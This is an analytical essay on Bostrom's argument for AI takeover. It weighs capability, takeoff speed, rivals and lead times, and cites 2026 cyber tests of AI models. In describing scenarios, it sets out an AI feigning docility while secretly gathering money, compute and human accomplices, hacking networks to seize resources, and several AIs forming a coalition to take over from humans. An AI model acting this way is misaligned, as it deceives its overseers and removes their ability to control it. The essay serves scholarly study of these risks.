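Davis is right that power doesn't rise in step with intelligence, though his example, elephants, can't write down what they learn. A member of the reading group argued that people 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as people today, so greater intelligence can't explain the huge growth in human capabilities since then. Another member replied that these people had already spread across the planet in a way that chimpanzees never did. Both are right, but most of the difference between a stone axe and a spacecraft comes from accumulated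 knowledge and equipment. This counts against the idea that intelligence brings power directly, but it also makes an AI's task easier. The AI could quickly read what people took thousands of years to write, and would only have to find out the rest.

Bostrom lists six tasks that would matter to an agent seeking control, and says a system good enough at one of them has the corresponding "superpower". The first two columns below follow his list, and the third shows what reasoning alone would not provide.

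| Superpower | What an agent might do with it | What it would need besides reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improve its own intelligence | Computers and electricity |
| Strategizing | Achieve distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents | Information about what the opponents are doing |
| Social manipulation | Recruit people and persuade governments | A way to reach them, and their continued trust |
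| Hacking | Take over computers, money and infrastructure | A network connection, and targets that stay connected |
| Technology research | Create weapons, surveillance systems and spacecraft | Laboratories, materials and time for tests |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy services and influence | Customers, and banks that will hold the money |

All six superpowers are cognitive, and Bostrom called the chapter "Cognitive superpowers". In the "Superpower" premise that Betz draws from it, the agent also has physical means, and this claim needs the most support.

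An agent has a superpower in some area only if its abilities there "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization", so superhuman skill isn't enough. A machine that could hack better than any person wouldn't have the hacking superpower if the world's security experts, working together and using their own software, could keep it out. Bostrom points out that at most one agent can have a particular superpower at any time.

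This is a much better standard than the 2012 comparison with individual humans, but it builds much of the conclusion into the definition. An agent with all six superpowers would be very hard to stop, but whether a superintelligence would have them is an open question. Bostrom says that a "full-blown" one would, and he argues that an agent skilled at improving its own mind could develop whatever other skills it lacked. This argument is good for skills but weaker for technology research and economic productivity, which also depend on equipment. Bostrom acknowledges that an AI working as an engineer might need a wide range of other abilities to deal with unexpected malfunctions or obtain its materials.

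### A takeover in four stages

Bostrom outlines a four-stage takeover to show how software could end up ruling the world. First, scientists build an AI that can improve itself. Second, it becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are, and its abilities grow rapidly. Third, it prepares in secret, pretending to be docile while it gathers money, computing power and human helpers. Fourth, once it is strong enough to do without secrecy, it acts openly. Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the details, because a superintelligence could probably think of a better plan than any human can.

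Most of the physical difficulties arise during the secret stage. Bostrom answers that a "superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands", and that one pliable human accomplice would probably be enough. This is fairly convincing as an explanation of how a superintelligence could gain access to the physical world, since many people already do paid work for customers they never meet.

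The argument is less convincing about experiments and time. In one version, which Bostrom takes from Yudkowsky, the AI starts by solving the protein folding problem and eventually builds nanotechnology. AI has since become very good at predicting protein shapes, and *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) mentions AlphaFold 2 as a Nobel-calibre breakthrough. Self-building nanotechnology has not followed. It still might, but knowing a molecule's shape is a long way from having a working machine. For the scenario to succeed, either every later design has to work almost the first time, or the agent has to run a great many tests unnoticed.

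Bostrom also assumes that the agent has "as yet no peers" in its world. He concludes that a superintelligence would probably rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its goals, "at least in the absence of intellectual peers" and of effective safety measures that people had arranged in advance.

### A threshold that Stone Age people passed

Bostrom's most exact statement about capability is his definition of the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". The definition assumes a patient system with a good understanding of existential risks, the risks of extinction or permanent ruin. A set of capabilities exceeds the threshold if and only if such a system with those capabilities would be able to "colonize and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe" when "it faced no intelligent opposition or competition".

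Bostrom argues that this threshold is very low. Humanity would pass it today, with no new technology, if it were united and wise. Natural disasters big enough to destroy humanity are rare, so it could put off dangerous inventions until it had improved its education and collective decision-making. He even suggests that humans passed the threshold 20,000 years ago, when they had fire and stone axes, though he admits there is "something queer" about crediting them with this, because they had no realistic chance of forming a singleton.

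A threshold that Stone Age hunters could pass measures whether an agent could eventually learn and build what it needed if nobody interfered, not whether it could defeat anybody. Such an agent has no deadline, so patience can make up for weakness. A retired couple with ordinary skills can build a house over fifteen years of weekends, but those skills would do little to stop a demolition crew sent by the council.

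On the conditional reading of the 2012 paper, the threshold gives Bostrom a reason to suppose that a superintelligence will eventually reach mature technology, which he had only stipulated in 2012. If it already has no rivals, it can run every experiment, build every factory and wait for the results. On the unconditional reading, the threshold doesn't help, because its definition applies only to an agent without opponents. It would be circular to argue that a superintelligence could overcome opposition and take over the world because it exceeded the threshold, since the argument would already assume that nobody opposed it.

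Bostrom makes this mistake easier to make when he applies the threshold to machines. He says that even limited forms of superintelligence would exceed it if they had some means of acting on the world. An ordinary screen would be enough today, he says, because the machine could use it to instruct a human accomplice. This example relies on human help, but the definition excludes human opposition, even though a civilisation large enough to contain the accomplice would also contain somebody who might report him.

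### Does the argument use two kinds of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon object that the case for existential risk mixes two senses of "intelligence", general and instrumental. Their objection also bears on capability, because one of the premises they examine is that a superintelligent AI "would be out of human control". A takeover requires more than that. Urban foxes, for example, are largely out of human control but don't control the cities they live in. Müller and Cannon accept the premise because they think it is hard to control things more intelligent than we are, which may well be true but doesn't show that such things would control us.

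Müller and Cannon ask how a purely instrumental reasoner would get beyond its original task. AlphaZero plays chess and Go at a superhuman level but has no knowledge of the rest of the world. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to step outside the "frame" of the board and realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon think that general intelligence includes this ability to move between frames. They compare an instrumental reasoner to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow his orders, and a general intelligence to the general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can see that dominating the world would help it win at Go couldn't also see that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

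Häggström replies that the machine could consider this idea without accepting it. A superintelligence could also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence would help it reject the suggestion. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is no better than breaking it, other things being equal. He regards all the reasoning in his examples as instrumental, even when it leads an agent to abandon its goal. In one example, a stronger AI offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if a paperclip maximiser will start caring about ecosystems, and threatens to smash the maximiser to pieces if it refuses. The maximiser agrees because that will lead to more paperclips. Häggström concedes that some of the issues remain unsettled because there may be objective moral facts.

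His reply is the better argument, at least about means. An agent can think broadly about how to get what it wants without ever questioning whether it should want it. The general in the comparison, for example, may reconsider every part of her campaign without asking whether her side deserves to win.

The two-intelligences objection therefore mainly challenges the motive premise. If Müller and Cannon are right, a very capable machine might decide against taking over the world, but it would be no less able to do so. Their point about frames does apply to capability, because skill at planning within a narrow description of the world gives an agent no power outside it. This was a bigger obstacle when the best-known systems played board games. A modern language model can discuss Go, electricity contracts and bank fraud in the same conversation. Müller and Cannon conclude that highly capable instrumental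 AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Faster thinking and the queue for the laboratory

Mathematics is a good test of how far reasoning can go by itself, because nobody needs a laboratory to check a proof. During 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Bostrom's assumption that a machine could reason better than any human is therefore much less speculative than it was in 2012. But reasoning alone can't finish a new alloy or drug, because somebody still has to make it and test what it does.

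Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. The scientists said it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall likewise reports that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the lab.

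AI companies have noticed the problem too. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on a discussion with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders and policymakers. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. They caution that gains in some research tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

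Suppose a project takes ten years, with six spent on reading, thinking and writing and four on experiments. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need four years, so it would be only two and a half times as fast. To go much faster, it would have to spend less time on experiments. If it chose its experiments so well that it needed a tenth as many, it could finish in about five months.

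The survey doesn't show how close a superintelligence would come to this. It covers human scientists who use today's tools in laboratories run by people, and a growing backlog may partly mean that they have more ideas worth testing. Codreanu, interviewed in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), said that discovery is still constrained by tasks that AI "may not yet be very good at". Robots could take over much of the laboratory work, but so far testing has not kept up with thinking, which is what one would expect if physical power takes more than intelligence. An agent with thousands of automated laboratories would have a much shorter backlog, but it would first have to acquire them.

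### A network with nobody on guard

The 2026 evidence on hacking is more alarming. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether AI models could break into a carefully designed system by themselves. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers considered likely threats, reviewed the network's security and did not deliberately plant any route for an attacker, so the models had to find their own.

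OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

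This is strong evidence that reasoning can give an AI access to other people's machines. A program that can break into well-designed networks for $50 each can obtain computing power, and perhaps money, without permission. In Bostrom's scenario, hacking also gives the AI direct control of robots and automated laboratories.

The model did have some advantages. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave it a head start. More importantly, no security team was watching. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists the same limitation for its simulated networks in general, which lack active defenders, defensive tooling and "alert penalties", so a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm.

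An attacker can keep retrying with better tools if nobody is defending the system, but defenders may end the attack the first time they notice it. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and the defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing each one. The attacker then has about a 36 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. This rises to about 90 percent if the chance of detection is 0.5 percent per step, and falls to 12 percent if it is 10 percent. A test without defenders cannot show which of these figures is closest for GPT-6.2 Astra, or what the model would do after somebody noticed, when the defenders might lock its accounts or unplug the machine it was using.

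Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, describes how a slightly earlier model performed against real software and hardware. It succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on between 14 and 17 percent at each level. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". This is rapid improvement, but it falls well short of Bostrom's hacking superpower, which would require a model to beat the combined efforts of all the world's defenders, many of whom would be using AI models themselves.

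### A world that fights back

Bostrom calls one part of chapter 6 "Power over nature and agents", but an agent could have either kind of power without the other. An agent that could build interstellar probes given a century might still lose to a technician who cut off its electricity on the first day. Opponents, unlike nature, learn the agent's plans and change their own in response, and they may leave the agent too little time for the patient research that the wise-singleton threshold assumes.

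An agent might also defeat people long before it could remake the world. Bostrom says it could hijack political processes or hack into existing human weapons, and neither would require it to invent anything. It would then depend on power stations and chip factories that people used to run, so it would need to keep them intact, and keep alive some of the people who could repair them, until it had replacements.

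The slow pace of laboratory work is therefore only partly reassuring. It would delay an agent that needed nanotechnology to take control, but an agent that could take control with existing technology could do its experiments afterwards, when nobody could interrupt them. To do that, it would have to be more powerful than whoever tried to stop it, which depends as much on its opponents' strength as on its own intelligence.

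## The no-rivals premise: why one agent would stand alone

The no-rivals premise assumes that no human group or other AI can stop the superintelligence or hold the resources first. It also rules out defeat by a coalition, since a superintelligence could be stronger than any single opponent and still lose to several together. Bostrom describes an agent that "faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition", but he doesn't say how strong an opponent has to be to count as significant.

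### Who counts as a rival?

An agent without rivals can still face opposition, as a landlord who owns every flat in a village would if all his tenants stopped paying rent. Humanity acting together would be like those tenants. Perhaps no government could compete with a superintelligence, but people run the power stations it depends on and could switch them off. They would first have to notice the danger and agree on what to do, which they might not manage in time. So whether humanity is significant opposition depends on how well people cooperate as well as on how clever the agent is.

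A hostile state acting alone might be unable to defeat the agent but still have enough missiles to destroy most of its data centres. The agent would then have to avoid provoking that state, so it could not determine global policy by itself. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum, similarly notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than the power to destroy, since it may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones.

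An AI's power to oppose another depends on its resources as well as its reasoning ability. If one AI controls a million chips and a fleet of drones, an equally intelligent AI running on one borrowed server is hardly an obstacle yet. A much less intelligent AI in charge of an army might be a more serious one.

Copies of the same AI are harder to classify. Bostrom suggests in section 2.2 that it may sometimes make more sense to tell software agents apart by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. A thousand copies that all want paperclips would then count as one agent. *What is a Singleton?* likewise allows that individuals who share the same basic values could form a single agency. This reasoning works for goals about the world, such as having as many paperclips as possible, but not for goals about the agent itself. Identical twins who each want to be world chess champion have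 the same ambition in a sense, but only one can achieve it.

Whether a distant civilisation counts as a rival depends on what the agent is trying to do. Inhabitants of the Andromeda galaxy who set out today couldn't interfere on Earth for at least 2.5 million years, so they wouldn't obstruct an agent that wants to rule here. They would still be rivals for the other galaxies within reach. Bostrom notes that many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. The no-rivals premise is therefore easier to satisfy for control of the Earth than for the unlimited expansion he describes in section 2.5.

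### Being alone and knowing it

An agent can have no rivals without being sure of it. Bostrom's definition of a singleton concerns whether rivals exist, while his warning about strategic complications concerns agents that don't know whether they have any. A takeover argument needs the agent both to have no rivals and to be sure of it. If somebody can stop the agent, its attempt may fail, and if the agent merely suspects that somebody can, it may not try.

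It would be hard for the agent to be certain that it had no rivals, because a weaker AI that feared a stronger one would have good reason to hide. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a second superintelligence is hiding, and each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it if it exists. After one unsuccessful search, the probability that a rival exists falls to about 11 percent, and after five to about 0.8 percent. These figures are too low, because a rival clever enough to escape the first search would probably escape the others too.

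### Bostrom's case outside the 2012 paper

Bostrom stipulated in 2012 that the agent had no rivals, but he had given some reasons to expect this in his 2003 essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He writes there that the step from roughly human-level AI to full superintelligence may take "days rather than years". He says the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" be unrivalled, and that it could kill all other agents, persuade them to behave differently, or block their attempts to interfere. He also expects it to develop weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely.

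Most of the essay's reasoning supports the capability premise, that a superintelligence would be powerful. Its main support for the no-rivals premise is the suggestion that superintelligence could arrive suddenly. If a project went from human level to superintelligence in a week, another project would have to make the same leap in almost the same week to compete. But Bostrom also points out that anyone with the hardware could copy an AI at almost no extra cost. An AI could use this to multiply, but a thief who stole a copy and could get enough computers to run it would also have a superintelligence as capable as the original.

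A lead of a few days matters only if the leader can make it last. In his 2005 note on singletons, Bostrom expected a leader to hold others back mainly in areas essential to its security. It could let people keep improving cars and medicines so long as nobody built another advanced AI. He added that with good enough surveillance and mind control, a singleton might prevent internal challenges forever. But he also acknowledged that trying to create a singleton by force could be costly and risky if the opposing powers were strong, and that the spread of cryptography might make centralised singletons harder to form.

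Bostrom discusses this premise most fully in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, where he asks whether any project would get a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let it dominate the world. The answer depends mainly on the speed of the "takeoff", the transition from human-level AI to something far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, Bostrom thinks the first project will almost certainly finish before any other begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, possibly without any of them getting far ahead. A takeoff of moderate speed could lead to either outcome.

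*The polarity problem* frames the question in similar terms, calling the outcome with one dominant AI "unipolar" and the outcome with several "multipolar". Which outcome occurs depends on how quickly the first power-seeking AI gains power compared with the delay before the next one appears. If the first gains power quickly enough, it can stop the newcomer from becoming established.

### What a six-month lead is worth

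Suppose a single number could measure an AI's capability, and one project is six months ahead of the next. The leader's system would be only 19 percent more capable than the follower's if capability doubles every two years, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability relative to a follower six months behind |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.19 times |
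| 1 year | 1.41 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 2 months | 8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

Nobody knows which of these ratios would be enough to take over the world. A 19 percent advantage might decide a battle between two otherwise equal armies, but a chess program 64 times as fast as its opponent still can't checkmate a lone king with only a king and knight. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says that if the United States or China reached superintelligence a week before the other, it wouldn't automatically gain supremacy. The outcome depends on the gap in capabilities, though a small initial gap could widen rapidly once one side automates its AI research.

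Bostrom has a simple model of this widening. Let *I* be the capability of the system and *c* the effort that people and other outside sources put into improving it. The system's rate of growth is

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*.

The sum in brackets is the total effort, including the system's work on itself. Multiplying by *I* reflects the assumption that each unit of effort achieves more as the system improves. The "crossover" comes when *I* equals *c*, so that the system contributes as much as everyone else. Bostrom chooses the numbers so that people's efforts alone would double capability every 18 months. The first doubling after the crossover then takes seven and a half months, and each later one is quicker.

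A second project might follow the same curve six months later. When the leader's system reached 1,000 times its capability at the crossover, the follower's would be at less than four times that crossover level. A follower only a week behind would be at about 100 times that level, giving the leader a tenfold advantage. In the equation, capability becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover, which is impossible. Bostrom says the assumptions would fail as the system approached physical limits, if not sooner.

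In this model, Bostrom also assumes that doubling the effort doubles the progress. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) reports that the researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between spending on a technology and how fast it improves. If extra effort has less effect than Bostrom assumes, the gap between the projects would widen more slowly.

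How large a head start might the leader have? Bostrom looks at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century and measures the delay between the first superpower to develop each one and the second. The approximate gaps were:

- atomic bomb: 49 months
- hydrogen bomb: 36 months
- satellite launch: 4 months
- human spaceflight: 1 month
- intercontinental missile: 4 months
- missile with several independently aimed warheads: 60 months

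Bostrom concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. By his definitions, that is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

These figures make it plausible that the first project to go through a fast takeoff would have no rivals for a while. But none of the six leaders took over the world, not even China, which kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, the longest monopoly among Bostrom's examples. We can't judge how much power a monopoly would give from its length alone, without some idea of what the technology can do.

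He also describes how a moderate takeoff could leave one project on top. In his example, a project starts six months ahead of its competitor, takes nine months to reach the crossover, and takes another three to reach strong superintelligence. When it finishes in month 12, its competitor is six months into its own takeoff, still in the slow part and three months short of the crossover. The example depends on most of the growth coming at the end. If progress were steady, the competitor would be halfway to strong superintelligence in month 12 and might be strong enough to resist.

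### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

A project could have a decisive advantage and never use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Bostrom thinks it may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage in those years. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry of any other country that started a nuclear programme. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who advocated launching or threatening a first strike.

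The United States proposed a gentler plan in 1946. Under the Baruch plan, it would have given up its nuclear monopoly, and an international agency would have taken control of uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have lost their vetoes on these matters. Stalin rejected the plan because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

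This is a good example of an unused advantage only if the advantage was decisive. Readers disagreed about that in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of Bostrom's chapter. One thought the Americans could have attacked Soviet cities with their few bombs and then built more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, that it had decent air defences, and that an attack might have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe.

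The sceptic has the better case, at least for the first year or two, when America had few bombs and had to deliver them by bomber. It had no nuclear rival then, but it still faced plenty of opposition. Perhaps it could have used its monopoly to dominate the world by 1948, but only through a war that Bostrom says would have been almost unthinkably costly.

Bostrom argues that several things that hold people back in such situations might not hold back an AI. People rarely stake everything they own on a coin toss to double it, because a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. An AI that valued each extra galaxy as much as the last would be indifferent to that bet and would take it at slightly better odds. People are also unsure how revolutions will turn out, but a superintelligence might have fewer doubts.

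Human conspirators also have to worry that their allies will turn on them. If sixty people out of a hundred seize power and exclude the rest, thirty-five of the sixty might then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five might exclude the last fifteen. So everyone has some reason to keep the existing rules. Bostrom thinks a single unified AI wouldn't have this problem. He adds that a lead big enough to disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anybody, would be much more tempting to use than the atomic bomb.

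These arguments mostly show that an AI could lack human inhibitions, not that it would. They also apply only if the AI makes the decisions. If people control the leading project, their inhibitions still matter, and they may lose their advantage while they hesitate, as the United States lost its nuclear monopoly within four years.

### Gradual progress, leaks and sabotage

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that any single project would get so far ahead without a sudden jump. In the same discussion of chapter 5, he argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would account for only a modest fraction of the world's output even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold, and that after a 1,000-fold rise it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were much more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with stealing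 everyone else's.

Christiano agrees with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would give somebody a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the rest of the world. In his example, a company's assets jump from 0.01 percent to 90 percent of the world's resources when everyone suddenly realises that AI research is worth far more than they thought. If people realise this slowly, they have time to buy shares, start competing companies or pass laws. He therefore thinks better communication and decision-making could make such a surprise much less likely.

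The economist Robin Hanson has a different reason to expect many competitors. In a passage that Brundage quotes, he argues that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it". On this view, advanced AI might arrive as many separate services, with one company's system designing drugs and another's drafting contracts, and no project would own enough of them to dominate. Large language models are some evidence against this, because one round of training can improve a model's abilities in law, chemistry and programming together. But several companies can do such training, so general-purpose AI doesn't have to come from one source either.

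Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that philosophers and AI researchers have not adequately supported the growth rates at which self-improving AI would quickly leave humans far behind. *Rebooting the singularity* defends the hypothesis against recent philosophical criticism with theoretical and empirical arguments. If Thorstad is right, Bostrom loses his best reason for expecting a lone superintelligence, because a fast takeoff is the only case in which he thinks competitors would almost certainly be absent. Slow growth would not guarantee a balance of power, however, because one project could still gradually pull ahead.

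Imitation and leaks would also narrow a lead. Bostrom compares the leader to a cyclist riding into a headwind while the others shelter behind. He adds that a rider who falls too far back loses the shelter, just as a company far behind the state of the art may not understand the leader's discoveries well enough to copy them. An AI might also keep secrets better than a human organisation, since it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach. This reply is stronger once the AI runs its own project, because until then the people working on it could leak its secrets.

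Rivals could also sabotage a project that frightened them. Bostrom expects powerful states to try to seize promising foreign projects by espionage, bribery or conquest, and thinks they might destroy the ones they couldn't seize. A state could hack into the project's computers or bomb its data centres. The leading project would then have rivals until late in the process, however good its AI was.

Sabotage works only if the rivals notice in time. Bostrom doesn't rule out a complete intelligence failure, and a takeoff of a few days would leave them very little warning. The leader can also sabotage its rivals. If the most advanced AI is better at breaking into its competitors' systems than they are at breaking into its own, mutual sabotage may increase its lead. An airstrike is harder to counter by hacking, so the objection is strongest for states that have the weapons for one and enough warning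 to use them.

### A decisive lead without an explosion

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo grants Christiano's picture of the future as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He still sees at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would gain the ability to take over the world.

He argues from military history that a 30-year lead during the industrial era would have been decisive if anyone had managed to get one. A single warship of a new type could often defeat entire fleets of the old type, and Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should have the same effect.

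In Kokotajlo's model, a project can lead without inventing more than everyone else combined, because each project can use all published ideas plus the ones it keeps secret. A project with 100 secret ideas is ahead of one with 10, even if the rest of the world publishes thousands, because both can use the published ones. He thinks leading companies could live on investors' money for years without selling their best work. Spies would narrow the gap but might not close it. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still finished its bomb four years after the Americans.

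Bostrom's main scenario ends with a six-month lead, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress. But he assumes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the industrial era, so six months should equal only 5 to 50 years. Matching the 30 years he started with would require progress at least 60 times as fast, which is within his range but far from its lower end.

Kokotajlo later found a bigger mistake in his argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). The same lead in ideas is a shorter lead in time when competitors discover ideas faster. Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that nobody else has, and its competitors discover 10 a year, which puts them three years behind. If a general boom in research raises their rate to 100 a year and the leader still has only 30 ideas they lack, they are less than four months behind.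 The leader would need 300 such ideas to keep its three-year lead.

The same correction applies to the 64-fold advantage in the table. A project that is six months ahead when capability doubles every two years is a quarter of a doubling ahead. If shared discoveries speed everyone up to a doubling a month and the project stays a quarter of a doubling ahead, its lead falls to about a week. To keep a six-month lead, the project would have to increase its advantage to six doublings, or 64-fold. That could happen if each project improves mainly through its own AI's work, as in Bostrom's model, but it is much less likely if most improvements come from research that everyone can read.

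Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still considers it possible, because he thinks a single corporation with 30 percent of the important research at the start of the takeoff would probably have enough. But he admits that when progress is widely distributed, his corrected argument leads to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion.

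Kokotajlo's disagreement with Christiano is narrower than it first appeared. Christiano accepts that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubts that a company could do it. Kokotajlo answers that a company wouldn't have to fight the American government if it could gain control of it through AI-assisted lobbying and some trickery. That would take political skill more than a technological lead over the whole world, so it is easier to imagine but harder to estimate.

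A lead could also become permanent without leaving the leader unopposed. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a situation in which better AI, wider use and reinvestment reinforce one another until others can no longer catch up. The leader would then stay richer than every other country, but the countries behind it would still have governments and armies, so it could still face significant opposition.

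### Measuring the lead from outside

Public test results give a rough idea of how far apart the leading projects are. The research group Epoch AI has a capabilities index that combines many tests into one scale. If one company's new model beats the previous record on such an index by five points, and the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, the gap represents roughly four months of progress. But the company's lead lasts only eight days if a competitor releases an equally good model eight days later.

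An eight-day lead would mean a capability advantage of less than 1 percent if capability doubled every two years, and about 20 percent if it doubled every month. But two companies with the same score on an index can still differ widely in things that matter for a takeover and that the index doesn't measure, such as how many chips they control, how well they protect their models from theft, and whether a government would defend them.

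The gap between the companies may also be larger than their released models suggest. Companies test models internally before releasing them, so one company's internal model could be a year ahead of the other's even when their released models are close. Secret leads of several years have occurred before in fields that need little equipment. Bostrom mentions that British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of modern encryption in the early 1970s, before academics published them in 1976 and 1978.

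Even a genuine tie between projects would not refute Bostrom's argument, because in his model projects that are almost level at the crossover can be far apart a year and a half later. A tie would be better evidence against the claim that some project already has the lead his argument requires.

### Several AIs in place of one

Perhaps a takeover would not require a lone agent. In the comments on his review, Kokotajlo says he has in mind powerful AI systems that decide to form a coalition and take over from humans, which he compares to a coup or a revolution. Systems from competing companies could do this even if they were all equally powerful. The relevant gap in power would then be between the AIs and humans, so competition among AI companies would protect people much less.

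This changes the premise from "no other AI can stop the agent" to "no outsider can stop the coalition". It also brings back the problem of the hundred conspirators. Each AI would have to trust the others not to exclude it once humans could no longer interfere, and any of them could warn the humans in exchange for a better deal. Cooperation would be easier for copies with identical goals than for strangers. It might also be easier for AIs that could inspect one another's code to check that their partners meant to keep their promises.

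A coalition that made its decisions as a single agency could satisfy Bostrom's 2005 definition of a singleton, but it wouldn't necessarily have a final goal of its own. If one member wanted paperclips and another wanted more digits of pi, they would have to agree on how to divide the galaxies, and the result might resemble a treaty more than one agent's plan. That difference might not matter much to people who had lost control of the Earth.

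## How rivals change the reasons to seek power

Rivals can stop an agent from taking control of the world, and the prospect of meeting them can give it a good reason not to try. Bostrom touches on this at the end of section 2.5, where his caveats cover an agent that starts late and finds the accessible galaxies taken, and a superintelligence that is unsure whether it has powerful peers. He writes that the second agent's reasons are complicated in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend".

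The late starter is a rather mild example, because it has lost an opportunity to gain power but still has reason to seek it. A farmer who arrives in a valley where every field has an owner can't claim unowned land, but he can still buy a field, rent one or try to steal one. His best choice depends on who the owners are and how they would respond. Bostrom doesn't discuss these questions about the late starter's rivals.

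Other agents also affect subgoals besides resource acquisition. In section 2.2, Bostrom explains that an agent may miss out on good deals if potential partners can't trust it. It might therefore adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify the change, although an agent on its own would normally protect its final goals from alteration. Knowledge can also harm an agent when others can tell what it knows. Bostrom notes that the standard models in which free information never leaves an agent worse off assume that other agents can't see into its mind. For example, a cashier is better off not knowing the combination of the safe if a robber can tell that she doesn't know it, because she is then no use to him.

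Rivals can also strengthen the reasons for seeking power. An agent with competitors may want weapons it would otherwise have no use for, or hurry to claim a galaxy it would otherwise have left for later. So we can't work out the subgoals of an agent with rivals just by weakening each subgoal of a solitary agent.

### A world that may be a test

The simulator in Bostrom's footnote 20, a more advanced civilisation that may be running our world as a computer simulation, is a rival that no search could find. Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument gives some reason to think that we may be living in such a simulation. A superintelligence could apply the argument to itself, and its reasons for action would then depend on what kind of simulation it was probably in.

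Suppose an AI that wants paperclips could either use the whole accessible universe or leave the Earth to people, which would reduce its total by one part in a million. It suspects that its world is a test run in a simulation. If so, only the simulator can make real paperclips, and it will make a thousandth of the number the universe could have provided if the AI spares people. The AI should then spare the Earth if it thinks there is more than about one chance in a thousand that its world is a test.

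But a simulator might reward conquest, or end the simulation once the AI's activities took too much computing power to simulate. If the AI had no idea which was more likely, these possibilities might cancel out. The footnote therefore gives a reason why an agent in control of everything it can see might still hold back, not a prediction that any agent would.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom's draft outline *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) takes this idea much further. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host" of one or more very powerful beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. They might be simulators, civilisations in distant parts of an infinite universe, inhabitants of other universes, or a god. He considers it "arguably not even likely" that the observable universe contains other civilisations, so the host is compatible with his 2012 assumption that space probes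 would find the galaxies empty.

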